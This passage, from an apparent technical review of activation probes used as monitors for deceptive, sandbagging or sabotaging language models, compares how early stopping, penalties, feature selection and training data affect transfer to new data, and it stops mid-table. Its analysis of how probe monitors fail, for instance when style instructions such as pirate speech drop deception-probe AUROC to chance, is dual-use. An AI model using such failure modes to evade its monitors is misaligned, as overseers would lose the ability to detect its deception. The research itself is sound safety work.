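This is weak evidence against early stopping. The 100,000 steps made about 40 passes through the data, so even the shortest run covered more than half of it. With the Adam optimiser, the probe could have moved away from its initial direction long before then. The test sentences also came from the same collection as the training sentences, so the experiment did not measure transfer.

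*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) differs somewhat on training time, warning that stopping before 24,000 steps, or about four passes through the data, may lower a probe's quality. It also recommends a small weight decay of around 0.01 over larger values. It judges quality by selectivity and a related information measure, again without a distribution shift.

Even if early stopping improved selectivity, selectivity would be a poor guide to transfer. A spurious feature that predicts the real labels can raise selectivity, because it raises accuracy on the real task without helping on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, instead treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, and low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have used spurious features. In the two-feature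 example, no probe could fit many random labels, so control accuracy would be near 50%. Selectivity would then be about 40 points for the early probe and 50 for the late one, yet each has 0% accuracy on one of the two target datasets.

The control task also has a flaw, because it gives each word a fixed random label and activations usually encode which word the model is reading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations can't help predict random labels. For probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in screenshots, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) shuffles the labels of individual examples, which avoids the fixed link between word and label.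 Shuffling can expose memorisation but not a shortcut that works on the real labels.

### Has anyone tested stopping time directly?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model probe on one dataset, varies only the number of training steps, and measures transfer to another dataset. There is more evidence on penalties, but it has mostly the same gap.

*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) reports a penalty sweep for probes that check the actions of AI agents managing computer networks. As C fell from 4 to 0.05, which strengthens the penalty, the activation probes' advantage rose steadily over a simple baseline that used observable features. The baseline's AUROC varied by less than 0.01. This fits the idea that high-dimensional probes overfit without a strong penalty. However, the sweep used validation splits of the same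 data, so it does not show whether a stronger penalty helps on a new dataset. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* varies C over five orders of magnitude, but on a single train-test split, and reports transfer results separately.

Similar scores on source data are also easy to overinterpret. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) argues that the deception signal is robust to the choice of penalty, because penalised and unpenalised probes both reach near-perfect AUROC. But these probes could still point in quite different directions, since many directions can separate the same high-dimensional data.

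Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found differences of this kind in a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To look for the features the probe relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of features from a large learned dictionary. Previous work had used a logistic regression with no penalty. Tiwari and colleagues refitted it with three penalty strengths and compared the 30 features with the largest weights.

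| C | Top 30 features shared with the unpenalised probe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4 |

(The counts follow from the reported overlap scores of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07.) Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% throughout. Tiwari and colleagues excluded the logistic probe from their main analysis because the features it relied on depended on an arbitrary choice of penalty. They instead used a truth direction with no hyperparameters.

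Their objection is sound for anyone who wants to interpret a probe's weights. But a probe used as a monitor only needs a direction that works, and one found without hyperparameters can still work badly. Tiwari and colleagues also didn't test how the penalised probes transferred. A top-30 list drawn from 16,384 features might change a lot after a modest rotation of w, so the small overlap shows that the probes differ but not how differently they would score new data.

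Ying and colleagues' results on lying suggest more directly that the penalty can affect transfer, since post-training hurt transfer in their two Qwen models only under a stronger penalty. Comparing the two penalties on the same model and target would answer the question here, but they were studying the effect of post-training.

Comparing difference-of-means probes with logistic regression can also test early stopping indirectly, because on balanced data the difference of means is the direction of the first gradient step, while logistic regression gives the direction of a fully trained probe. Xie and colleagues got mixed results with their one-component probe, as we would expect if the early direction is better for some shifts and worse for others. But these comparisons only cover the start and end of training, so they can't show whether stopping somewhere in between would beat both.

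Outside probing, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows that regularisation can change what a model does on new data while hardly affecting its performance on familiar data. The study trained small transformers to classify sequences of symbols. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule based on the first symbol, with about 55% accuracy on the shifted test set. With weight decay, every one-layer model instead learned a rule based on equal counts of symbols. But weight decay can remove a feature from these models altogether, because they learn their own representations, whereas in a probe it can only change the weight on features that the language model already computes.

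Testing this directly on probes would take little compute. A researcher could train one probe, save its weights after 1, 10, 100 and more steps, and score each version on the same target datasets. The layer, pooling rule and activation scaling would have to stay fixed, and random starting weights would obscure the directions the probe learns early in training. Repeating the run with several penalty strengths would show whether a penalty can reproduce the effect of early stopping.

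### Stopping on source validation data

Researchers usually stop training when the loss on held-out source data no longer improves. Since the loss can rise briefly and then fall again, they add a patience setting, the number of passes through the data to wait for a new minimum. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) trains linear probes on an image model for up to 50 passes and stops once the validation loss has stayed above its minimum for more than three. Hewitt and Liang's default was to halve the learning rate after every pass without a new minimum and to stop after four such passes in a row.

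Probes fitted with a standard solver usually have no stopping time to tune, so researchers choose the penalty on validation data instead. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. For linear probes, they held out 20% of the training data and chose from eight penalty strengths between 0.001 and 10,000. For small nonlinear probes, they also used early stopping on validation loss, with a patience of 10. They note that they didn't test transfer between domains, such as from maths to code.

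Validation loss can show when a probe has begun to fit noise or become overconfident. It is a weaker guide to the direction of w, since on separable data it can rise while accuracy improves. Tuning by validation loss can also favour no regularisation at all. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, tuned weight decay this way, and none of the selected probes used any. This makes sense if weight decay gave no benefit on the source data, but some might still have helped under a shift. The paper also notes that this type of weight decay is not equivalent to an ℓ2 penalty under an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, so results for one may not apply to the other.

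AUROC on source validation data avoids the problem of overconfidence. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* uses it both to choose the penalty for its linear probe and to stop training its nonlinear probe, with a patience of five passes. But AUROC changes in jumps and soon plateaus.

In the two-feature example, early stopping on validation loss and early stopping on validation AUROC can select opposite probes. Suppose we evaluate the probe every 100 steps on validation examples from the source distribution. The validation loss keeps falling, so a patience rule based on loss never stops training, and we get the late probe. The AUROC stays at 0.99 from the first step until about step 1,000, when it rises to 1. A rule based on AUROC with a patience of five evaluations would therefore stop at step 600, still with the early probe. The two probes differ by only 0.01 in AUROC on source data,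 but they differ greatly on either target distribution.

| Data | AUROC of early probe | AUROC of late probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source validation | 0.99 | 1 |
| Target, weak feature reverses | 0.81 | 0 |
| Target, strong feature reverses | 0 | 1 |

No rule based on the source validation curve can choose the right stopping time for both targets. The training and validation data are the same whichever target the probe will face, so the curve is the same and the rule must choose the same time. More generally, if a spurious feature predicts the label as well in the validation set as in the training set, relying on it lowers the validation loss.

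*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) contains a practical example. The study chose C from three values using 90 of its 360 source examples, refitted the probe on all 360, and then kept it fixed. In networks with random weights, accuracy on fresh text with numbered sentences was 20.6–28.9%. It fell to 11.1–12.2% when the same text had no numbers. Splitting numbered text into training and validation sets could not have revealed this dependence. (Removing the numbers also shortened the text and moved the tokens, so the numbers themselves may not be the whole cause.)

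### Validating on a different kind of data

A validation set from another dataset can reveal a spurious feature if the feature's relation to the label differs there. In the two-feature example, a few labelled data points in which the weak feature reverses would show that the late probe fails. But the validation shift must resemble the target shift. If the strong feature reversed in the validation set and the weak one reversed in the target, validation would select the late probe, which has 0% accuracy on the target. Validation also can't detect a spurious feature that predicts the label in both the source and the validation set, however different the two datasets look.

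Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used this approach to choose between deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on simple factual statements, with different instructions to be honest or deceptive. They selected one probe using 50 replies from each of three deception datasets, and excluded those replies from the final evaluation. The selected probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721 over ten datasets, compared with 0.689 for the probe trained with the standard instructions.

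Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset, using its test labels, raised the mean to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because the same labels were used to select and evaluate the probes, but it suggests that much of the possible gain depends on knowing the target. The 0.721 may also be slightly high as an estimate for entirely new datasets, since three of the ten datasets supplied validation examples. Natarajan and colleagues used this procedure to choose between training instructions. They also tuned the penalty but didn't report how much it mattered, and nobody has shown that the same procedure would find a good stopping time.

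Small validation sets are better for detecting severe failures than for choosing exactly when to stop training. With 25 honest and 25 deceptive replies, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to detect a probe that ranks the replies backwards, but usually too noisy to choose between two stopping times whose AUROCs differ by 0.02. Testing both on the same replies reduces the noise in the comparison, because probes from nearby stopping times tend to make the same mistakes.

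Probe settings may need to be chosen again for each language model. In *Telling FIBS*, the settings selected for one nonlinear probe ranked sixth of 32 on another model, Kimi K3, with an AUROC of 0.917 compared with 0.946 for the best settings. If a dataset is used to choose the stopping time or the penalty, the probe's score on that dataset is a biased estimate of transfer, so a fair test needs a separate dataset.

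## Does limiting the features a probe can use improve transfer?

Limiting a probe to the right features can greatly improve its transfer, but so far researchers have reliably found those features only by using labels from the target data. Without those labels, choosing features by their apparent meaning has helped a lot on one target and only a little on another.

To limit a probe, we choose k directions at right angles to one another and let the probe see only how far an activation extends along each. Put the directions, each of length 1, in the columns of a matrix U. The probe learns a vector a of k weights, and its score is

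a·(Uᵀx) + b = (Ua)·x + b.

This is still a linear probe, with w = Ua. Choosing features therefore means confining w to the subspace that contains the chosen directions.

Early stopping only delays a probe's use of directions in which the activations vary little, so no stopping time gives a probe that relies on a low-variance direction and ignores a high-variance one. Feature selection can give such a probe, because the weights along excluded directions stay at zero however long training lasts. The resulting margin on the source data cannot be wider than that of the unrestricted maximum-margin classifier, since the unrestricted search also covers every classifier that uses only the selected directions.

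### A small set of components that transfers

Yoo and Skapars tested feature selection on their role-playing data, which contain 59 honest and 172 deceptive replies after removing ambiguous ones. They computed the principal components of the standardised activations (at most 230, given 231 replies) and kept the 100 with the most variance. They stopped at 100 because later components match the features of a sparse autoencoder less closely, which suggests that these later components are harder to describe in words.

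The probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.874 on replies where a model that had hidden its insider trading was asked to confirm that it had done none, 0.706 on replies where the model had to report on its trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data, using the same 100 components, reached 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869 respectively. The components therefore contain enough information to separate the classes, and the source probe fails because it combines them badly.

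Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search for a better combination. Starting with no components, they tried adding each of the 100 in turn, fitted a probe on the source data each time, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target data. They repeated this until no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They ended up with 15 components on average for the trading reports, 8 for the trading confirmations and 14 for sandbagging.

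| Probe | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source-trained, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components chosen greedily | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Part of the benefit may come from making it harder for the probe to memorise the training labels. By Thomas Cover's 1965 formula, a random labelling of 231 points has about a 3% chance of being linearly separable in 100 dimensions, and practically no chance in 15. With the full activations, any labelling is separable if the 231 activations are linearly independent. But a small number of dimensions isn't enough by itself. When Yoo and Skapars took the same number of components in order of variance, the probe matched the greedy one only on the trading confirmations, where the full probe already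 did well.

The greedy scores show what selection could achieve for someone who already had labelled target data. Yoo and Skapars chose components using four-fifths of the target examples and measured AUROC on the remaining fifth, so the scores are not inflated by testing on the examples used for the search. But the search still needed target labels, which a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception doesn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the result an upper bound on transfer. It isn't a strict mathematical limit, because a greedy search tries only a tiny fraction of the roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 components from 100 and may miss a better set.

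The sandbagging score may also be inflated by a shortcut. In the released sandbagging data, the benchmark a question came from nearly determines the label. If the same is true of the replies that Yoo and Skapars used, the search could have raised AUROC by choosing components that respond to the subject of the question. Testing on the held-out fifth wouldn't expose this, because the same correlation would be present there.

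### Why the obvious rankings fail

Yoo and Skapars then tested whether a simpler rule would find the same components. They ranked the components by their influence on a probe, measured as the size of each component's weight times its standard deviation. Ranking with a probe trained on the source data gave transfer about as poor as using the full activations. Ranking with a probe trained on the target data gave good transfer to the trading reports, but below-chance transfer to sandbagging. In both cases, the final probe got its weights from the source data.

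It may seem odd that the components that best separate the target classes could give a score below chance. The reason is that a component has to separate the classes in the same direction in both datasets. Suppose the components vary independently, with a variance of 1 within each class. Let sₖ be the gap between the deceptive and honest means along component k in the source data, and tₖ the same gap in the target data. The best source probe gives component k a weight proportional to sₖ, so the component adds sₖtₖ to the gap between the average target scores. The AUROC on the target is

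Φ( Σ sₖtₖ / √(2Σ sₖ²) ),

where both sums run over the selected components. Here is an invented example with four components.

| Component | Source gap s | Target gap t | Product st |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 |

With all four components, the source probe has an AUROC of 0.40 on the target. Keeping only the two with the largest source gaps, A and B, gives 0.45. Keeping only the two with the largest target gaps, B and D, gives 0.42. A greedy search picks B and C, which gives 0.83, and stops because adding A or D would lower the score.

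Each ranking uses the size of only one gap, but transfer depends on the product of the two, including its sign. Yoo and Skapars found correspondingly little overlap between the greedily chosen components and those that best separate the target classes. The two sets shared 4 of 13 components for the trading reports and 1 of 7 for the confirmations. The example also shows a limit of selection, which can remove component D but can't reverse the sign of its weight. A probe trained on the target data would give D a large negative weight and reach 0.96.

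### Choosing components by their descriptions

Yoo and Skapars had more success without target labels by asking GPT-5-mini to interpret the components. For each component, they showed it the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring source examples. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. It gave no component a rating above 6, and it gave 19 components a 6 in both of two runs.

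A source-trained probe on those 19 components reached an AUROC of 0.881 on the trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy one. On sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. It also did better than a probe on the 19 components with the most variance and a probe on the remaining 81. The sandbagging gain of 0.056 is modest, since each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 with 621 replies.

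The ratings contain some information about transfer, though it is hard to say how much. The greedy search chose five components for more than one target, and three of these had the top rating. One contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, another contrasts innocuous explanations with incriminating specifics, and the third picks up hedged, defensive wording such as a press office might use. If 19 of the 100 components have the top rating, five chosen at random would include at least three top-rated ones about 5% of the time. One of the other two, which contrasts medical leave with project updates, was rated only 3.

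Similar descriptions also received different ratings. GPT-5-mini gave a 6 to a component that contrasts denial with admission, but a 3 to one that contrasts denial or deflection with admission, because it judged the second to depend more on explicit uses of "No". Both are among the components the source probe relies on most. A useful control would be 19 components drawn at random from outside the first dozen or so. If they did nearly as well, most of the gain would come from dropping the components that dominate the source probe, and the descriptions would add little.

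All these results come from one layer of one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars also didn't remove the selected components while the model was running, so the descriptions of the components may not match their role in the model's behaviour.

### Subspaces from personas

The subspace can come from data other than the probe's training data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built one by having Llama-3.2-3B answer questions in character. For deception, they used eight deceptive personas (such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower and an archivist) and a default assistant. Each persona answered the same ten questions about what to disclose, under two versions of its instructions. They averaged the layer-14 activations over all of a persona's answers to get one vector per persona, then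 used the principal components of these vectors to define the subspace. They built a sycophancy subspace the same way, with personas such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

The first component separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, with the default assistant close to the harmless group. Mahadik and Skapars then projected activations from five deception and five sycophancy datasets onto the first three components and trained a logistic regression on those three numbers. These probes transferred better than probes on raw activations for most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where the raw probes transferred worst. Some did worse when tested on the dataset they were trained on. A subspace built from both kinds of persona also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy, and tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave broadly similar results.

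Some of the gain may come from information about the behaviour that the subspace adds from outside the source dataset, rather than from using fewer features. Mahadik and Skapars chose the personas to be harmful or harmless, so the leading component is close to a difference of means between the two groups, and using it is much like adding labelled examples. They also tested random subspaces and the leading principal components of the datasets themselves to isolate the effect of using fewer features, but they plot the results without discussing them in the text.

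The raw probes had 3,072 weights and between 84 and 599 training examples, with the ℓ2 penalty fixed at scikit-learn's default, C = 1. A stronger penalty might have produced some of the same gain. Six of the ten test sets have 40 examples or fewer. With 20 examples in each class, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one pair.

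### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder gives a much larger set of directions to choose from than principal components do, often more than 100,000. Only a few of its features are active at a time, and researchers hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. Feature j has a value of

zⱼ = eⱼ·x + cⱼ

if this exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise, where eⱼ and cⱼ are learned. A probe on k selected features gives each a weight aⱼ and adds up aⱼzⱼ. For activations that switch on the same features, this is a linear probe whose w is the sum of aⱼeⱼ over the active ones. When a feature switches off, its direction drops out of w.

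In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes restricted to selected autoencoder features often transferred worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They used Gemma-2-9B and an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, and selected the features whose average values differed most between the two training classes. They tested transfer on shifted data for eight of their 113 tasks. For three tasks they translated the texts, for three more they altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and for two language-understanding tasks they used existing, more extreme versions.

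One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The feature does respond to living rooms, so it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, but it doesn't represent the concept across languages. A reader couldn't tell this from its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors".

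Selecting features by their descriptions helped only a little. Kantamneni and colleagues took eight features for each of three tasks and asked a language model, o1, to rank their descriptions by relevance, moving down any that looked spurious given the planned shift. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a question-answering task. It failed on a third task, identifying politicians, which seems to need several features. In the living-room task, the feature o1 ranked last, about laboratory materials, transferred slightly better than the one it ranked first (0.648 against 0.640). Kantamneni and colleagues didn't establish why, but suggest that the description may be poor or that the test set may contain its own shortcut.

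Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in a 2025 post on probes for harmful intent in user prompts, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on harmful requests and ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to the harmful prompts and wrapped harmful text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The shifted test set used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks.

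A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training set and did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a probe with only a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to use a spurious one.

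To see whether the autoencoder was losing relevant information, they trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations on held-out source data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data. Whatever the autoencoder discards hardly matters on the source data but matters more after the shift. (Some of the contrast may be a ceiling effect, since AUROC on the source data is almost 1.)

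The comparison slightly understates the value of autoencoders, because Smith and colleagues first used theirs to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe's near-perfect transfer doesn't show that it would have ignored those cues. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders aren't essential for this kind of check. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an autoencoder feature showed them that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have learned the same from an ordinary probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on millions of tokens of other text.

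Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, disputed the interpretation of these experiments in a discussion of the DeepMind post. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a probe whose only constraint is that it use few features, and that a fairer test would have people decide which features to allow or forbid. He and his colleagues had earlier done this for a classifier trained on short biographies, removing features related to gender without using gender labels. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

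His objection fits the results on principal components. Smith and colleagues chose features by their mean difference between the training classes or by an ℓ1 penalty, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Both methods select features only by how well they predict the source labels, as does the ranking by source-probe influence that failed for Yoo and Skapars. All three methods will therefore select a spurious feature if it predicts those labels well, no matter how clearly the autoencoder represents it.

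### Where the studies seem to disagree

The most favourable evidence for autoencoder probes comes from OpenAI. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends them over probes on raw activations when a developer doesn't have the compute to run the model on an extra prompt. The experiments used a version of GPT-4o and covered four tasks: detecting harassment, violence and incorrect answers, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

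The recommendation rests mainly on tests without a distribution shift. Tillman and Mossing also tested whether harassment and violence probes transfer from English to other languages and from one conversation format to another. Among probes that performed equally well on the source data, autoencoder probes did worse than raw-activation probes on the target data in two of the four comparisons.

| Study | Autoencoder probe | Raw-activation baseline | Autoencoder probe without shift | Autoencoder probe with shift |
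| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token | Last token | Slightly worse on average | Often worse |
| Smith and colleagues | Up to 50 features, maximum over tokens or one fixed token | Linear probe | Nearly equal with enough features | Worse |
| Tillman and Mossing | 1,000 features, maximum over tokens | Last token | Better on most tasks | Worse in two of four comparisons |

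The studies disagree about performance without a shift, and pooling probably explains much of the difference. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value across the text, so their autoencoder probe could use a brief passage of harassment in the middle, while the baseline used only the last token. Taking the maximum suits autoencoder features because they are zero on most tokens and positive where the concept appears. Individual entries of raw activations have no such meaning, and taking their maximum lowered the performance of raw-activation probes in the OpenAI tests. For film reviews, where the last token probably contains most of the signal, the pooled autoencoder probe did worse than the last-token methods when training data were scarce.

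Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the results for autoencoder probes depend on the baseline. Autoencoder probes on the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use a raw-activation probe that learns how much weight to give each token. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

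The findings on transfer conflict much less. None of the three studies found a consistent advantage for autoencoder features under a shift, and *When Benchmarks Lie* likewise reported that raw activations transferred better to left-out datasets of malicious prompts. In the OpenAI tests, the autoencoder probes fell behind mainly when the language changed. That would make sense if many of their features, like the one for "living room", respond mostly to English, though Tillman and Mossing didn't examine individual features.

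Changing the model's input worked better under these shifts than changing the probe's features. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the raw activations at the last token. This probe matched or beat the ordinary last-token probe in all the transfer tests, but it requires running the model on the extra text.

### Does variance predict transfer?

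In the role-playing data, the variance of the activations along a component is a poor predictor of whether that component will transfer. Yoo and Skapars ran the greedy search on each full target dataset, with components ranked from 1 (most variance) to 100 (least). The chosen components had a median rank of 62 for the trading reports, 71 for the confirmations and 46 for sandbagging. A random choice would have a median of around 50, so the search did not consistently favour high-variance or low-variance components.

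The source probe, by contrast, relied heavily on high-variance components. Ten of the 15 components with the most influence on it were among the first 12. We would expect this from an ℓ2 penalty.

A wide margin, an ℓ2 penalty, early stopping and keeping only the leading components all push a probe towards high-variance directions. In these data, those directions seem to have been specific to role-playing, so applying these methods more strongly would probably not have helped on the two harder targets. It would have done little harm on the trading confirmations, where the leading components transferred as well as the greedily chosen ones. Whitening is a natural alternative to try on these data because it removes the advantage of high-variance directions, but it would also give more influence to every low-variance component, including those whose relation to deception reverses in the target.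 The analysis also leaves out components beyond the 100th, for which a sample of 231 replies gives the least reliable estimates.

Variance was a better guide in the persona experiments, where the first three components were enough to improve most transfers. This is because Mahadik and Skapars gave every persona the same questions and averaged over the answers, which removed most of the variation in topic and left differences between characters chosen for their honesty or dishonesty. Role-playing replies also differ in subject, setting and style, which can easily account for more of the variance than deception does.

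## How much does the choice of training data matter?

Just as Mahadik and Skapars asked every persona the same questions, a developer can control what varies in the probe's own training data.

### What a contradicting example does

Two training examples can have the same label and differ only in a spurious feature, which points towards the right label in one and the wrong label in the other. As long as the probe gives the feature no weight, both examples have the same score, so the gradient scales them by the same factor. Their contributions to the gradient for the feature's weight are then equal and opposite, and they cancel.

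If all the training data come in such pairs, gradient descent from w = 0 never gives the feature any weight, however long it runs. The maximum-margin and ℓ2-penalised solutions give it none either. If one of them did, reversing the sign of that weight would produce a second, equally good solution, and each problem has only one. (Adam rescales each entry separately, so for Adam the cancellation is exact only if the feature lies along a single entry.)

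Real data are rarely this well matched, and a few exceptions may not stop a classifier from using the spurious feature. In the earlier calculation with 100 examples, the maximum-margin classifier memorised the ten exceptions and still used that feature. The table shows the results of the same calculation with more exceptions among the 100.

| Exceptions | Spurious contribution to majority margin | Score of a new exception |
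| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| 30 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The classifier starts to label new exceptions correctly when its training data contains about 35 exceptions. A difference-of-means probe would mislabel them until the split was almost exactly even, because it cannot fit the exceptions it was trained on. Without noise to memorise, a single exception was enough for the maximum-margin classifier. The number needed therefore depends on how easily the probe can memorise and how it is trained.

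*Telling FIBS* shows how to build contradictions into a dataset. Many of its examples start with a truthful or false answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The label depends on whether the reply is false. "Yes" is false after a false answer and true after a truthful one, so if the four combinations are equally common, neither the reply nor the earlier answer predicts the label on its own. A linear probe can succeed only if the language model has already combined the two.

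### Changing the style of the replies

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to test the effect of varied data. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to give a false answer. A logistic regression on the activation at the last token of each reply separated the two sets of replies with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

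The study then added a style instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", to both kinds of prompt. It used the original probe to score 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each style.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pirate | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Shakespearean | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Childlike | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
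| Formal academic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Slang | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Robotic | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Poetic | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Sarcastic | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The paper's explanation is that the probes had learned small stylistic differences between honest and deceptive replies, that a style instruction overrides these differences, and that larger models follow such instructions more faithfully. But the differences can't have been just word choice, because a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the two smaller models and just under 0.5 on the two larger ones.

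For the 4B and 27B models, the study trained new probes on the original replies plus replies in the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles. It then tested them on the other four styles.

| Unseen style | 4B, original data | 4B, styles added | 27B, original data | 27B, styles added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
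| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Probe performance on the 27B model rose from 0.485 to 0.983, but most of that gain didn't come from the styled data. In the second experiment, the probe trained only on the original data already reached 0.921. The paper attributes this to a change of layer, from 27 to 34, when the best layer was selected again. The 4B probe also rose from 0.78 to 0.92 on the same four styles without any styled training data, for reasons that are unclear.

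The comparison within the second experiment is fairer because both probes use the same layer. In that comparison, training on the styled data closed about three-quarters of the gap to a perfect AUROC. The second experiment also gives little evidence that probes on larger models are more fragile, since the two probes trained on the original data did about equally well.

These probes seem to detect that the model has been told to deceive, whether or not its reply is false. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. In the two models where the study checked, the probes separated these replies from honest ones as well as they separated the real lies.

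Adding styles can't remove this dependence, because every deceptive example, in both training and testing, includes an instruction to give a false answer. Nobody knows whether such a probe would detect deception by a model that hadn't been told to deceive. The study could not include a sandbagging dataset because at most one usable example per model passed its filters, and that dataset would also have used instructions.

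### One direction or several?

The same study tested whether deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations by training probes on only the top k principal components. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with k = 1, depending on the model, between 0.91 and 0.99 with k = 5, and at least 0.994 with k = 50. The paper concludes that no single direction is enough.

This doesn't follow, because the full logistic regression also scores activations along a single direction, w, and it reached at least 0.998. Setting k = 1 tests only the direction in which the activations vary most, which need not be the one that best separates the classes. The result shows that w is spread over several principal components.

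A second test looked for components of the honest-deceptive differences that vary more than expected by chance, and found none. But the chance level came from randomly reversing the signs of the difference vectors, which leaves their spread around zero unchanged, so the test could hardly have found any.

Poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence for several directions. The study also trained probes on roleplaying and on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. On the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.46 on roleplaying and 0.15 on contradicted beliefs. Retraining each source probe at the target's best layer didn't help on average in the two largest models. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the six transfers on the 27B model averaged 0.42 in the main results but 0.60 in a repeat at the same layers. The study didn't train on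 two kinds of deception and test on the third, so it doesn't show whether varying the kind of deception in the training data would help as much as varying the style.

### Which instructions should the probe contrast?

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions matters. Each training example is a short factual statement, inserted as the model's reply under a system prompt instructing it to be either honest or deceptive. Every statement appears under both prompts, and the probe is trained to predict which prompt was used. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

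The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
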